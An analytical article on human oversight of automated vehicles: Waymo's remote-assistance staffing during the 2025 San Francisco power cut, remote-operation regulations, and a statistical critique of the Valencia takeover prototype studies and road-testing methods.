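Waymo's ratio limits how much of the driving people can be doing, although we can't calculate the request rate from it. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, or about 340 miles (550 kilometres) for every hour that one agent is on duty. Nobody can drive 340 miles in an hour, so the cars must be doing nearly all the driving.

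### What driverless taxis mean for the 2019 premise

In February 2026, Waymo was providing more than 400,000 paid trips a week in six US cities with nobody at the wheel. Gil and colleagues had called full autonomy "a utopia" in the short or medium term and expected every autonomous car to need an attentive driver until about 2030. Their example was the Google car, the project that became Waymo. Their prediction about drivers on board proved wrong for this kind of service within seven years.

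The premise still holds if full autonomy means driving anywhere, in any conditions. Waymo's taxis work only within a limited operational design domain, and people still answer questions, talk to the police and collect stranded cars. The framework applies to those tasks too, but the human profile and the precondition change. The person is now one of a pool of trained workers, and the car must check whether any of them is free instead of whether someone's hands are on the wheel.

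### How many helpers a fleet needs

Suppose 100 vehicles each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes a helper 30 seconds. That is 3,000 seconds of work per hour, so the fleet occupies 3,000 ÷ 3,600 = 0.83 of a helper on average.

One helper is enough on average, but the cars would often have to wait. If requests arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait is around two minutes. A second helper reduces it to about six seconds. A car may be blocking a street while it waits, so a fleet manager should set staffing by the longest acceptable wait, even though helpers will be idle for much of their shift.

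If the request rate rises tenfold, the same fleet generates work for 8.3 helpers, so it needs at least nine. Suppose only two are on duty, and each car stands still until it gets an answer. Two helpers can answer 240 requests an hour. At ten requests per hour of driving, 24 moving cars generate that many. The other 76 stand in the queue for about 19 minutes each, even though no car has broken down.

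By the same calculation, halving the number of requests has the same effect as doubling the staff, and software can do it across the fleet at once. Halving the handling time works equally well. Another method, used by Zoox, is to monitor how busy the helpers are and make fewer taxis available when they are overloaded.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic signals dark. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for a remote helper to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and describes a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and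 directed its cars to pull over.

Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get vehicles moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times and that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. SFCTA describes the event as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but the Assembly's figure counts stops, and one car can stop several times.

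The staffing sum explains part of this. Suppose 1,000 of 3,000 cars are in the affected city, and each goes from making one request an hour to ten. Those cars would need 83 helpers and the other 2,000 would still need 17, for a total of 100. Waymo reported having 70 agents two months later. The request rates are guesses, but they show how a fleet with plenty of spare capacity on a normal day can run short of helpers when one city has a problem.

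The reported number of crossings is harder to reconcile with a simple shortage of agents. Even if all 7,000 had needed a 30-second check, 70 people could have done the 58 hours of work in 50 minutes. So either the requests arrived in a short burst, or they took much longer than usual, or only some of the agents could handle them. Waymo's account supports the first explanation. The other two are also plausible, because helpers need longer to judge a junction full of confused drivers, and Waymo lets its agents handle only the types of request they are certified for. The 7,000 figure also excludes failed crossings.

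Stanford CIS (the Center for Internet and Society) observed that some of the taxis were blocking others, so clearing the gridlock may require moving certain cars first. A system that sends each request to the next free helper cannot choose that order. Someone needs to see the whole street and have the authority to decide which car moves.

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the demand for remote confirmations. It gave its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer of these checks, which it had introduced out of caution when its fleet was small. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale of automation, a car that waits for approval is at level 5 for that decision, and the update moves some of these decisions to a higher level. This is the right direction if the cars cross dark junctions safely, as most evidently did. But the update addresses only power cuts,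 and something else may cause the next surge in requests.

In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxi fleets could handle an earthquake. An earthquake could also bring down the mobile network, and then no number of remote helpers would be enough. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over without a connection. Fleet operators would need to show that hundreds of cars can do so at once, on damaged streets, without blocking fire engines.

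Cars did harm in the power cut by standing still, and the Cruise taxi did harm by moving, so the fallback plan has to depend on why the car stopped. After a collision with a person, the car should stay where it is until someone has checked. At a dark junction, it should clear the road as soon as it can do so safely.

### One person and several drones

Jane Cleland-Huang and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame face a related staffing problem with small drones for emergencies, such as searching for a missing person in a river. One operator supervises several drones that fly and search by themselves. When a drone's image software detects a possible victim, the operator looks at the picture and decides whether it shows a person.

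Suppose five drones each report a possible sighting every two minutes, and the operator needs 20 seconds to judge each one. The operator then spends 50 seconds of every minute judging sightings, or 83% of their time. A fleet of 100 taxis would keep an operator equally busy if each taxi made one request an hour and each request took 30 seconds. The number of machines per person is therefore a poor measure of workload without the request rate and the time each request takes.

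A taxi helper answers one question and returns to the pool, usually without dealing with that car again. The drone operator, by contrast, is responsible for the whole search and has to remember which stretches of river the drones have covered. An interruption takes up more than the 20 seconds, because the operator then has to work out again where the search stood.

Cleland-Huang's group has also proposed that a drone should lower its autonomy and involve the operator more when its vision software becomes unreliable. This is sensible for one drone, but several drones in the same fog will all need more help at once, which is the same problem that arose in the power cut. A designer could limit how many drones can request help at once and have the rest hover, climb or return to base. A hovering drone doesn't block traffic, but its battery limits how long it can wait.

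### Rules on remote operation

Germany has allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas since 2021, under an amendment to its Road Traffic Act. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, it must propose a manoeuvre and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge it. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, and it must enter a minimal risk condition if the connection fails. The supervisor's job is close to remote assistance. A separate ordinance has permitted remote driving since 1 December 2025, for a five-year trial period.

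California's rules, which the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026, cover both kinds of remote worker. Both need a driving licence, though the DMV has confirmed that a foreign one is valid. Companies must train them for their tasks and give them a way to immobilise the vehicle. A manufacturer's safety case, its structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough, must include the average and maximum delay on the connection and evidence that operations remain safe with those delays. The rules limit remote drivers of heavy trucks to 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour period on duty, but set no such limit for remote drivers of other vehicles.

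Several provisions address the failures of December 2025. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds. The longest hold during the power cut was over 100 times that. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles, and California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives companies two minutes to direct their fleets to leave it. A limit on response time is a better rule than a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles because it remains meaningful as the cars improve, but it works only if companies also meet it on the worst day of the year. There is no similar guarantee for a car waiting for advice at a junction.

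The UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation 185, its first regulation for fully driverless systems, on 24 June 2026. It covers cars, buses and lorries. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the manufacturer has to use a safety case and a safety management system to show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The fleets depend on people for remote assistance, but GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG*, a summary of the responsible working group's plans, lists this among the subjects that the original version of the regulation does not address.

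## Testing the design on a prototype car

Gil and colleagues at the Universitat Politècnica de València in Spain tested their framework on a series of prototypes. Their results bear on three claims: that the software follows its specification, that designers work faster with the method, and that drivers take over safely. Evidence for one claim does little to support the others, because a designer can quickly write a bad specification that the software then follows perfectly.

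| Claim | Main study | Participants | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software follows its specification | 28 test cases on a bench prototype (2019) | People playing the driver | Messages, driving mode and fallback plan |
| Drivers take over safely | Trial of a simulated car (2020) | Six friends and relatives | Response times, workload and opinions |
| Designers work faster with the method | Comparison with ordinary coding (2020) | 22 master's students | Time, correctness and opinions |

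### A car that stays on the bench

The 2019 prototype has the controls and sensors of a car but no engine or wheels. An Arduino, a circuit board for hobby and laboratory electronics, reads most of the sensors and reports any change. A Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, handles the messages, the driving modes and the seven collaborative tasks.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
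| Radio-frequency identification (RFID) tags, with a reader in each of two seats | Identify who is sitting where |
| Small camera | Tracks the driver's eyes |
| Contact sensor on the steering wheel | Detects hands |
| Sensors on the brake and accelerator | Measure how hard the driver presses |
| Sound sensor | Measures the noise level in the car |
| Speaker, microphone, button and a dashboard on a web page | Carry messages between driver and car |

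The driving functions are minimal. The software can switch between assisted driving and "AutoPilot" and report that the car is about to enter a city, but it does not steer around obstacles. This is reasonable for testing takeover logic, which depends more on timing and the driver's state than on how the car holds its lane.

However, the bench removes some of the hardest parts of the problem. The car recognises a qualified driver by an RFID tag, so the software treats anyone wearing the driver's tag as licensed. It also counts a driver who faces forward as attentive. A prototype like this can show what the software does when it has the right facts about the driver, but not how often a real car would get those facts wrong.

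### Twenty-eight test cases

Gil and colleagues used equivalence partitioning, a standard technique in which the tester divides all possible inputs into groups that the software should treat alike, then tries one example from each. They defined four groups by whether the person cooperates and whether the situation is favourable at the start. Applying these groups to each of seven tasks gave 28 test cases.

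They publish the four cases for T1, in which the driver asks the car to drive itself and then supervises it.

| Test | Driver at the start | Driver's behaviour | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC01 | Attentive, hands on the wheel | Cooperates | The car announces autonomous mode and drives |
| TC02 | Inattentive, hands off the wheel | Does what the car asks | The car asks the driver to take the wheel and pay attention, then announces autonomous mode and drives |
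| TC03 | Attentive, hands on the wheel | Does not react | The car announces autonomous mode and drives |
| TC04 | Inattentive, hands off the wheel | Does not react | The car makes both requests, then carries out the fallback plan |

In TC01 and TC03 the driver is ready from the start, so the car has nothing to ask for, and a cooperative driver behaves just like an uncooperative one. They are really the same test. (This is peculiar to T1. In a takeover, a driver who is ready can still refuse to confirm.)

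The three distinct tests that remain cover only three of 27 possible cases. Each of T1's three conditions (seat, attention and hands) may be met from the start, be unmet until the driver corrects it, or stay unmet, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 cases. The tests omit the driver who takes the wheel as asked but keeps reading a phone, and the driver who responds just before or just after the five-second limit, where a programming error is most likely to show.

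Testing all 27 combinations would have taken little effort. The car's surroundings are simulated anyway, so a short program could feed the software made-up sensor readings and check each response.

### The driver who never became ready

TC02 began with the car in assisted mode and the driver facing away from the road with her hands off the wheel. She asked for autonomous driving. The car prompted her, by voice and with a message and icon on the dashboard, to take the wheel and pay attention. She did both. A text message then announced autonomous mode, and AutoPilot started. All of this matched the expected result.

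A car built exactly as the published diagram shows, with its inverted trigger, would have failed TC02. The researchers wrote the expected results by hand in a separate table, and the code matches that table. So TC02 is evidence that the prototype does what its designers meant.

TC04 began the same way, but the testers told the driver not to react. The car made both requests, and she ignored them. The car then announced autonomous mode on the dashboard and, after five seconds, carried out the fallback plan.

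Gil and colleagues count this as a match without explaining the discrepancy. The expected result for TC04 includes no announcement of autonomous mode, and their execution model does not allow one because this driver never met the precondition.

The announcement may have been true, in which case the car began to drive itself while the person meant to supervise it was not doing so. It may have been false, in which case the driver could read that the car was driving itself when it was not. Or the written account of the test may be wrong. A false announcement would be the most dangerous on a road, because the driver could stop driving and leave nobody in control.

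If the car did start driving, that may have been the safer choice, because the driver had asked for autonomous mode while neither watching the road nor holding the wheel. If the car had refused, nobody would have been steering during the five seconds before the fallback plan began. A better specification would have the car take control at once as a protective measure, tell the driver that it is going to stop, and announce autonomous mode in the ordinary way only when the driver is ready. That would make the start of T1 more like T5, the emergency handover.

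The mismatch probably went unnoticed because the expected results include only what the car must do. A tester looking for two requests and a fallback plan would find all three and mark the test as passed, whatever else appeared on the dashboard. For a machine that shares control with a person, the expected results should also include what the car must not do, starting with announcing a mode that it has not entered or should not enter.

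The researchers describe individual outcomes for only two test cases, TC02 and TC04. For the other 26, they give a general conclusion that the tasks behaved as specified. The tests do show that a team can turn the framework's diagrams into working software, which was one of the two questions the researchers set out to answer. The claim that the software follows its specification has weaker support, because one of the two described outcomes departs from that specification.

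The tests are not enough to support the conclusion that the car avoids annoying its driver. They checked that each message used the signal the design assigned to it, for example that a low-attention message appeared as text. Finding out whether the messages annoy drivers would require testing them with drivers.

### A message nobody had specified

The most useful result of the 2019 tests was finding that T6, the takeover at the edge of the city, lacked a feedback action. In the original version, the car transferred control to the driver without reporting the new driving mode. Gil and colleagues noticed this while checking the tasks and added the action.

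A test derived from a specification cannot reveal what the specification leaves out, so someone has to go through the task and notice that they don't know who is driving. The same weakness appeared in the 2020 user study, where first-round ratings for understandability were poor in most tasks. Gil and colleagues traced the poor ratings to missing feedback at the end of each task and again added messages to report the driving mode. The best argument for building a cheap prototype early is that in both cases it exposed a fault that could have been serious in a real car.

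### Six people in a simulated car

The 2020 study used a human operator in place of the automatic prototype to play the part of the car, a technique designers call Wizard of Oz. The operator had a web page that listed every task and action, and clicked on it to trigger each message and set the driver's supposed state. The participant had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, a speaker, a button and a dashboard modelled on a Tesla Model 3's, with driving sounds in the background.

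The six participants were friends and relatives of the researchers, three women and three men aged between 19 and 55. None had used an autonomous car. Each did six tasks in the same order, starting with the planned takeover. The six did not include the 2019 task in which the driver takes back control unprompted. During the 30-second gaps between tasks, the researchers encouraged participants to use their phones.

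| Task | Mean response time |
|---|---|
| Supervised autonomous driving | 1.35 seconds |
| Takeover | 1.30 seconds |
| Emergency handover | 1.25 seconds |
| Emergency takeover | 1.15 seconds |
| Supervised manual driving | 1.05 seconds |
| Handover | 0.95 seconds |

Gil and colleagues classed anything up to 1.42 seconds as acceptable, so every task passed. That limit is double 0.71 seconds, which they give as drivers' mean reaction time to things on the road, citing a report by Triggs and Harris. They don't explain why the limit should be double the mean. Li and colleagues, who designed the controller that warns drivers in advance, cite what appears to be the same report for a range of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so the 0.71-second figure is also open to question.

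The average can also be below the limit when some people exceed it. If five people took 1.2 seconds to respond to the takeover and the sixth took 1.8, the mean would be 1.30 seconds.

More important, the limit has little to do with whether a takeover is safe. The task allows ten seconds, and a slower response can be more careful. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2024) cites an experiment by Walch and others in which drivers watching a video had four or six seconds before they reached fog. Their response times did not differ significantly, which suggests they reacted to the request immediately, without assessing the situation. The Valencia participants had no traffic to assess, so we cannot tell from their response times whether they would have assessed it.

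The times are also suspiciously short, at less than half the average in the experiments that Zhang and colleagues reviewed. This may be because the Valencia participants could expect a request about every half-minute and had little to do when it came. Gil and colleagues suggest the opposite bias, that people responded in a more relaxed way than they would on a road because they knew they were in an experiment. Both effects are possible, and the study has no comparison group that could separate them.

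The emergency takeover was 0.15 seconds faster than the planned one, but it always came later in the session, so practice could explain the whole difference.

The questionnaire responses were favourable. On average, participants rated the car above 4 out of 5 for how well it shared control and how understandable it was, and between 3 and 4 for its level of intrusiveness. But the researchers label the scores generously. They call an average of 3 to 4 "very good" and 2 to 2.9 "acceptable", although 3 is the midpoint of the scale, so a group that on average disagreed with a favourable statement about the car could have produced an "acceptable" result.

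They measured workload with NASA's Task Load Index, which covers six kinds of demand. Mental demand was mostly low but rose in some tasks, and physical demand was low except in tasks that required more attention. Participants reported good performance with little effort or frustration. Their answers about time pressure varied so much that the researchers concluded people had not understood the question. This is unfortunate because how rushed a driver feels is one of the most relevant things to know about a takeover. The six participants may also have understood the question but felt different levels of time pressure.

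The participants' comments were more specific than their scores. One participant wanted more feedback while the car drove itself, and another wanted text instead of an icon to show the car's state after a takeover. Both comments were about the messages that show a driver who is in control.

The researchers justify the small group with a well-known recommendation to test usability on about five people at a time. That recommendation is meant for finding design faults to fix, and the study did find some. Six people are too few to estimate how often drivers will take over safely, and because they were personal acquaintances, they probably answered the questionnaire more kindly than strangers would have. The study does not support the claim about safe takeovers, because no participant had to drive through anything after taking control.

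### Do designers work faster?

The comparison of design methods is the strongest of the group's experiments because it has a control group and random assignment. The participants were 22 master's students at the university who had experience programming in Java but none with systems that keep a person in the loop. Eleven wrote the takeover task directly in code. The other 11 first designed it with the framework's diagrams, then chose the signals for each attention level and completed the code from templates. Both groups had up to one hour and were given a worked example of another task, the handover.

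| Measure | Coding directly | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work correct | 84.09% | 93.63% |
| Time taken | 51.45 minutes | 36.63 minutes |
| Perceived ease of use (of 5) | 2.56 | 3.63 |
| Perceived usefulness (of 5) | 2.14 | 3.95 |
| Intention to use (of 5) | 2.31 | 4.31 |

The difference in time is convincing. The students using the method finished almost 15 minutes sooner, a saving of 29 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is about 8 to 22 minutes. The true saving may be larger, because at least one student in the coding group used the full 60 minutes and the time limit may have cut off the slowest results.

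The cause of the time saving is less clear, because the group that used the method also had the code templates. A template that already contains the structure of a takeover would save time whether or not anyone drew a diagram first. A third group with the templates but no diagrams would have separated the two effects. The distinction may not matter to a company deciding whether to adopt the method, unless it already has good templates.

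The satisfaction scores need more caution. The experiment was part of a university course, and the researchers did not reveal its purpose. Even so, students who had just worked through a tutorial on an unfamiliar design language may well have guessed which method the researchers preferred. Each student also used only one method, so none could compare the two directly.

### What p = 0.075 means

The students who used the method got 9.5 percentage points more of the work right. The p-value was 0.075, which means that if the two methods were equally effective, a difference at least this large would arise by chance in about 7.5 per cent of such experiments. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant only if that figure is 5 per cent or less, so Gil and colleagues kept the hypothesis of equal effectiveness and concluded that there is "no difference" between the methods.

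That does not follow. A result that misses the threshold leaves the question open, and the range of differences compatible with the data shows how open it is. The standard deviations were 15.30 points for direct coding and 7.10 for the method, so the standard error of the difference is

√(15.30²/11 + 7.10²/11) = 5.09 points.

For two groups of 11, a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.09 standard errors in each direction:

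9.5 ± 2.09 × 5.09, or from about −1 to 20 points.

The method could be anywhere from 1 point worse than direct coding to 20 points better. To show that the two are equally effective, the researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, say 5 points either way, and then show that all the plausible differences fall within that range. Here the plausible differences extend far above it. If anything, the data suggest that the method is more effective.

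The difference between the groups is fairly weak evidence. The coding group had only 11 people, so one low score can move its average a good deal. Without the student who scored lowest, at 50 per cent, the group's average would be 87.5 per cent and the difference would shrink to 6.1 points.

The claim that designers work faster is therefore the best supported of the three, but only for novices building one small task with templates provided. The experiment does not extend to professional teams, who have to agree on a design and maintain it for years. A higher share of correct work also does not mean that the takeover is safer, since "correct" here means that the work meets the requirements the researchers supplied.

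### A prototype that adjusts itself

The 2019 tests had also shown that most of the seven tasks followed nearly the same pattern, which suggested that software could generate much of the code. *Modeling and "smart" prototyping human-in-the-loop interactions for AmI environments* (Gil, Albert and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that does this. "AmI" stands for ambient intelligence, meaning computing built into everyday surroundings. The designer specifies a task, the tool generates a prototype, and users try it in a browser-based simulator.

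The new element is a prototype that changes in response to its users. A neural network uses the user's state, the current action and the response time to classify the action as disturbing, unnoticed or suitable. If the action is disturbing, the software replaces its signal with a more discreet one, and if it is unnoticed, with a more conspicuous one. The design is updated to match, which gives the designer a version for each user to combine into a final one.

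The researchers collected 400 examples from ten users and labelled each by hand with their judgement of how the user had perceived the action. They used 360 examples to train the network and kept the other 40 for testing, and they report an accuracy of 96.75 per cent. No whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives that percentage, but 387 out of 400 gives it exactly. The figure may therefore include training examples, which would make it too high. It also measures agreement with the researchers' labels, and the users might have described their reactions differently.

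A more basic problem in applying this to a car is that a takeover request is supposed to disturb someone who is reading, so a user's annoyance is a poor reason to weaken it. In the worked example, the network classifies the takeover announcement as disturbing, and the software replaces the spoken message and text with an image, a beep and a vibration of the steering wheel. This change may do no harm, since sound and vibration both work well as takeover signals. But a designer using such a tool should set a minimum strength for safety-critical messages and apply user preferences only above that minimum.

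In one of the two experiments that followed, six researchers from the group's own research centre used the method to design a takeover, while two experimenters played the end users. The six researchers rated the method's usefulness at 4.19 out of 5, their intention to use it at 4.33, and its ease of use at 3.47, which was not clearly above the neutral score of 3. Colleagues of the inventors tend to rate favourably, so the weak score for ease of use is probably the most informative.

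In the other test, 15 students tried a simulated car over two to four sessions, with the prototype adapting to each of them. Most triggered fewer fallback plans in the last session than in the first, and 80 per cent rated the adapted design as more acceptable overall. The adaptation mostly made the car's actions harder to miss. In the first session, two-thirds of the students were unaware of some actions. After adaptation, 53 per cent said that some actions disturbed them, up from 20 per cent, but 93 per cent found the general level of intrusion acceptable.

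It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the adaptation, because no group repeated the sessions with an unchanging prototype, and people get better at a task with practice. The stopping rule adds another bias. Each student continued until a session in which the network found nothing to correct and the software made no changes, so the last session would tend to look better than the first even if the earlier changes had achieved nothing.

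The simulator is also less like a real car than the 2019 bench was. The user takes the wheel by clicking on a picture of it and changes the direction of the driver's gaze with the arrow keys. This setup can show whether people notice a message and understand what they are supposed to do, but not how they would steer.

### Measuring what happens after the transfer

The countdown experiment in *Your Interface, Your Control* recorded driving performance, gaze, workload and the brain's electrical activity as well as reaction time. Its design is different, so it does not replicate the Valencia results, but it shows how a takeover can be measured more fully.

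Such measurements are most needed when a design scores well on questionnaires. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) notes that drivers can rate the information in a takeover request more highly without becoming objectively more aware of the situation, and argues that researchers must judge a driver's preparation by following it through the transfer of control. For the car approaching the city, researchers would have to put traffic around it and record whether the driver noticed the lorry in the next lane, how smoothly they steered and braked, and how close the car came to a collision after it gave up control.

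## Moving from the bench to the road

Researchers need traffic to measure a whole takeover, and testing in traffic can injure people. Development teams therefore move towards road tests in stages, using each stage to answer questions that they cannot answer in the others.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Driving simulator | Which of two designs works better, even just before a crash | Exact response times on a road |
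| Car with a hidden human driver | Whether people understand the driving modes in real traffic | How the automation itself fails |
| Test track | What drivers do when a real car does not avoid a staged hazard | How often such hazards occur |
| Supervised public-road trial | Where and how often the car needs help | How untrained owners respond |
| Monitoring after release | Rare failures and the effects of months of use | Causes that the car does not record |

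### Simulators

Liang and colleagues' experiment with 57 drivers illustrates well what a simulator allows. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) describes a nine-takeover design of the same kind at Delft University of Technology. The request came at a random moment between 30 and 60 seconds into each session, and drivers rated the experience after every takeover. All the requests came on straight roads, to reduce simulator sickness, so the results do not show how people take over in a bend.

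*Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports a Toronto experiment in which older adults with and without cognitive impairment completed two 12-minute automated drives, each with four takeover requests. The requests came on straight and curved roads at 50 and 100 kilometres per hour, by day and by night. Nobody could responsibly run this experiment with the same people on a motorway.

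Simulators also let researchers test waking a driver to take control. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, the seat reclined to 45 degrees while the car drove itself, and some participants had permission to sleep. The car then raised the seat and gave participants 30 seconds to take over before stopping.

It is harder to tell whether people behave the same way in a simulator as on the road. *Beyond Basics* distinguishes two standards for simulator validity. A simulator has absolute validity if its measurements do not differ statistically from those on the road. It has relative validity if changing a factor, such as the driver's blood alcohol, has a similar effect in both places.

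For takeovers, the evidence supports relative validity. *A toolbox for automated driving on the STISIM driving simulator* (Eriksson, de Winter and Stanton, 2018) describes a comparison between a simulator study and a road study with a matched sample. Drivers passed control to and from the car about 30 per cent faster on the road, but the times had a similar spread. At that ratio, a transfer that takes five seconds in the simulator would take about 3.5 seconds on the road. None of these transfers was urgent, so the ratio may not apply to a sensor failure.

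*Your Interface, Your Control* warns of the opposite bias. Its simulator times may be shorter than real ones, because owners will drive for longer between requests and some participants could roughly predict when the next one would come. Both biases may exist, since a real car seems to make people respond faster and long uneventful drives probably slow them down. The road comparison did not isolate the effect of long drives. A designer can reasonably use a simulator to choose between two alerts, but should confirm any time limit in a real car.

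### A hidden driver on a real road

In the car version of the Wizard of Oz technique, a hidden, trained driver controls the car, and the participant experiences the driving as automated. Participants can therefore try a feature in real traffic that engineers may not have finished building.

For *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), sixteen people drove a car with manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a public highway. They thought aloud as they drove and gave long interviews afterwards. Drivers made errors when switching between modes, which matters because a switch between Level 2 and Level 3 changes the driver's duties without changing how the ride feels.

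Sixteen people are enough to find common problems. If a confusing display misleads one driver in ten, the chance that at least one of 16 will be misled is 1 − 0.9^16, or 81 per cent. If it misleads one in a hundred, the chance is only 15 per cent.

An earlier study, *Drivers’ Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System* (2023), tested 20 drivers in rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. The simulated automation became available only in suitable conditions, and the takeovers were not urgent. The first Level 3 cars operated under similar conditions.

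The hidden driver is also the method's main limitation. A person doesn't make the same errors as software, such as mistaking a shadow for a lorry or losing a lane marking, so the method cannot reproduce the automation's own mistakes. Hidden drivers also get tired. Streubel (2020) presents plans for a Wizard of Oz study on a motorway around Gothenburg, in which some stretches would have no automation because of time limits on the hidden driver. The 30 participants were to be Volvo Cars employees, who may know more about driver assistance than most customers do.

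### Test tracks and supervised trials

Researchers can let a real car fail on a closed track. The clearest example is the 2018 work by Victor and others, which the NTSB cites. After about 30 minutes of highly reliable supervised automation, the vehicle in front changed lanes to reveal a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although reminders had kept their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel.

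That is 28 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 19 to 39 per cent. The researchers chose the hazard because the automation would not handle it, so the figure describes what happens once such a hazard appears, not the risk of an ordinary journey.

Only public roads have the ordinary mixture of hazards. L3Pilot, a European research project that ended in 2021, tested Level 3 functions from several carmakers and reported about 400,000 kilometres of motorway driving, half of it automated. In *L3Pilot Deliverable*, Metz, Wörle and colleagues (2021) document the project's work on how people's experience changes with longer use. L3Pilot's successor, Hi-Drive, began in 2021 and aimed to extend the conditions in which automation works, so that it hands back control less often.

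Trials like these are better evidence about the car than about the driver. They can show, for example, whether the car detects the end of its operational design domain early enough. But a prototype usually has a trained safety driver, who expects trouble and watches for it. If Hi-Drive's approach succeeds, there will also be fewer takeovers per kilometre to study.

Even long trials are short compared with the distances between serious crashes; governments count motorway deaths per billion kilometres. If a car covered 200,000 automated kilometres without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as one in about 67,000 kilometres.

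### Monitoring after release

Monitoring is the only stage that covers actual owners over months or years. If the drivers of 10,000 cars each take over twice a week, the manufacturer can observe 20,000 takeovers a week, and a failure that occurs once in 1,000 takeovers will appear about 20 times. But the public bears the risk, so this stage should catch only failures that the earlier stages could not.

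The study of hands-off warnings by Mueller and others (2025) shows what data from everyday driving can reveal about drivers' behaviour. No comparable study has yet tested whether simulator findings hold when owners take over from Level 3 cars on the road.

Manufacturers can use "leading" indicators to measure risky situations before anyone is hurt. The European Commission has tested such indicators on a US dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that, given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the indicator would rank the crash as riskier about 88 per cent of the time.

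Useful indicators for takeovers would include the share with late responses and the share with hard braking just after the transfer. The car should also log successful takeovers, because a manufacturer that records only failures cannot calculate the failure rate.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a team runs *n* takeovers and none fails. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

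p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a clean run would be a less than one-in-20 event.

| Independent trials, no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 28 | 10% |
| 57 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 trials, dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

The Valencia simulated-car trial had six participants. Even if all six had taken over perfectly, the design could still fail more than a third of the time. None of Liang and colleagues' 57 drivers crashed, which is much better evidence but is still consistent with a crash in one takeover out of 20.

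### Why some trials do not count

The bound of 10 per cent for 28 trials does not apply to the 28 test cases on the Valencia bench. The formula requires trials drawn at random from the takeovers that will happen on the road, whereas Gil and colleagues chose their cases to cover different kinds of input. A thousand runs of the case in which the driver ignores every prompt would mostly produce the same result. Scripted cases can show whether the software handles a particular situation, but not how often that situation arises.

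Repeating the test on one driver causes a different problem, because the result may not hold for other drivers. Suppose 2 per cent of drivers always fail, perhaps because they cannot hear the alert, and everyone else always succeeds. A team that picks one driver at random and runs 299 takeovers with that driver has a 98 per cent chance of seeing no failures. The formula would then give an upper bound of 1 per cent, half the true rate. With 299 different drivers, the chance of seeing no failures would be about 0.2 per cent.

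Real drivers fall between these extremes, and statisticians describe how alike one person's results are with a correlation, ρ. If each driver makes *m* takeovers, a common approximation for the number of independent trials they are worth is

total takeovers ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Liang and colleagues' 57 drivers made 513 takeovers in total. If ρ were 0.5, these would count as 513 ÷ 5, or about 103, independent trials, and the upper bound on the crash rate would be 2.9 per cent. Treating all 513 as independent would lower that bound to 0.6 per cent.

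Drivers also get faster with practice, and correcting for correlation among a driver's repeated takeovers doesn't remove that bias. To estimate how owners will respond after an uneventful month, a team should use only each person's first takeover and keep the later ones for comparing designs.

Researchers repeat trials with the same drivers because testing each driver only once takes a lot of time. If each driver sits through 20 minutes of automated driving before a single request, 299 drivers need about 100 hours of driving, plus the time to recruit and train them.

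### Writing an acceptance criterion

"Drivers take over safely at the end of the motorway" is too vague to serve as a criterion, because a team could declare almost any result a success. A testable criterion specifies who takes over, in what situation, how quickly, how well they drive afterwards and how often they may fail. The team has to define all of this before it collects any data.

Here is an example for T6. The values are illustrative.

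| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Population | Licensed drivers sampled at random from the car's likely buyers, with no employees and nobody who has taken over in this car before |
| Scenario | A planned exit at 130 kilometres per hour in moderate traffic, after 20 minutes of reading on the car's screen |
| Time limit | First conscious steering or braking within ten seconds of the request |
| Driving afterwards | For 30 seconds, no unintended lane departure, no moment less than 1.5 seconds from a collision, and no rating of "endangerment" or worse from most of three expert raters |
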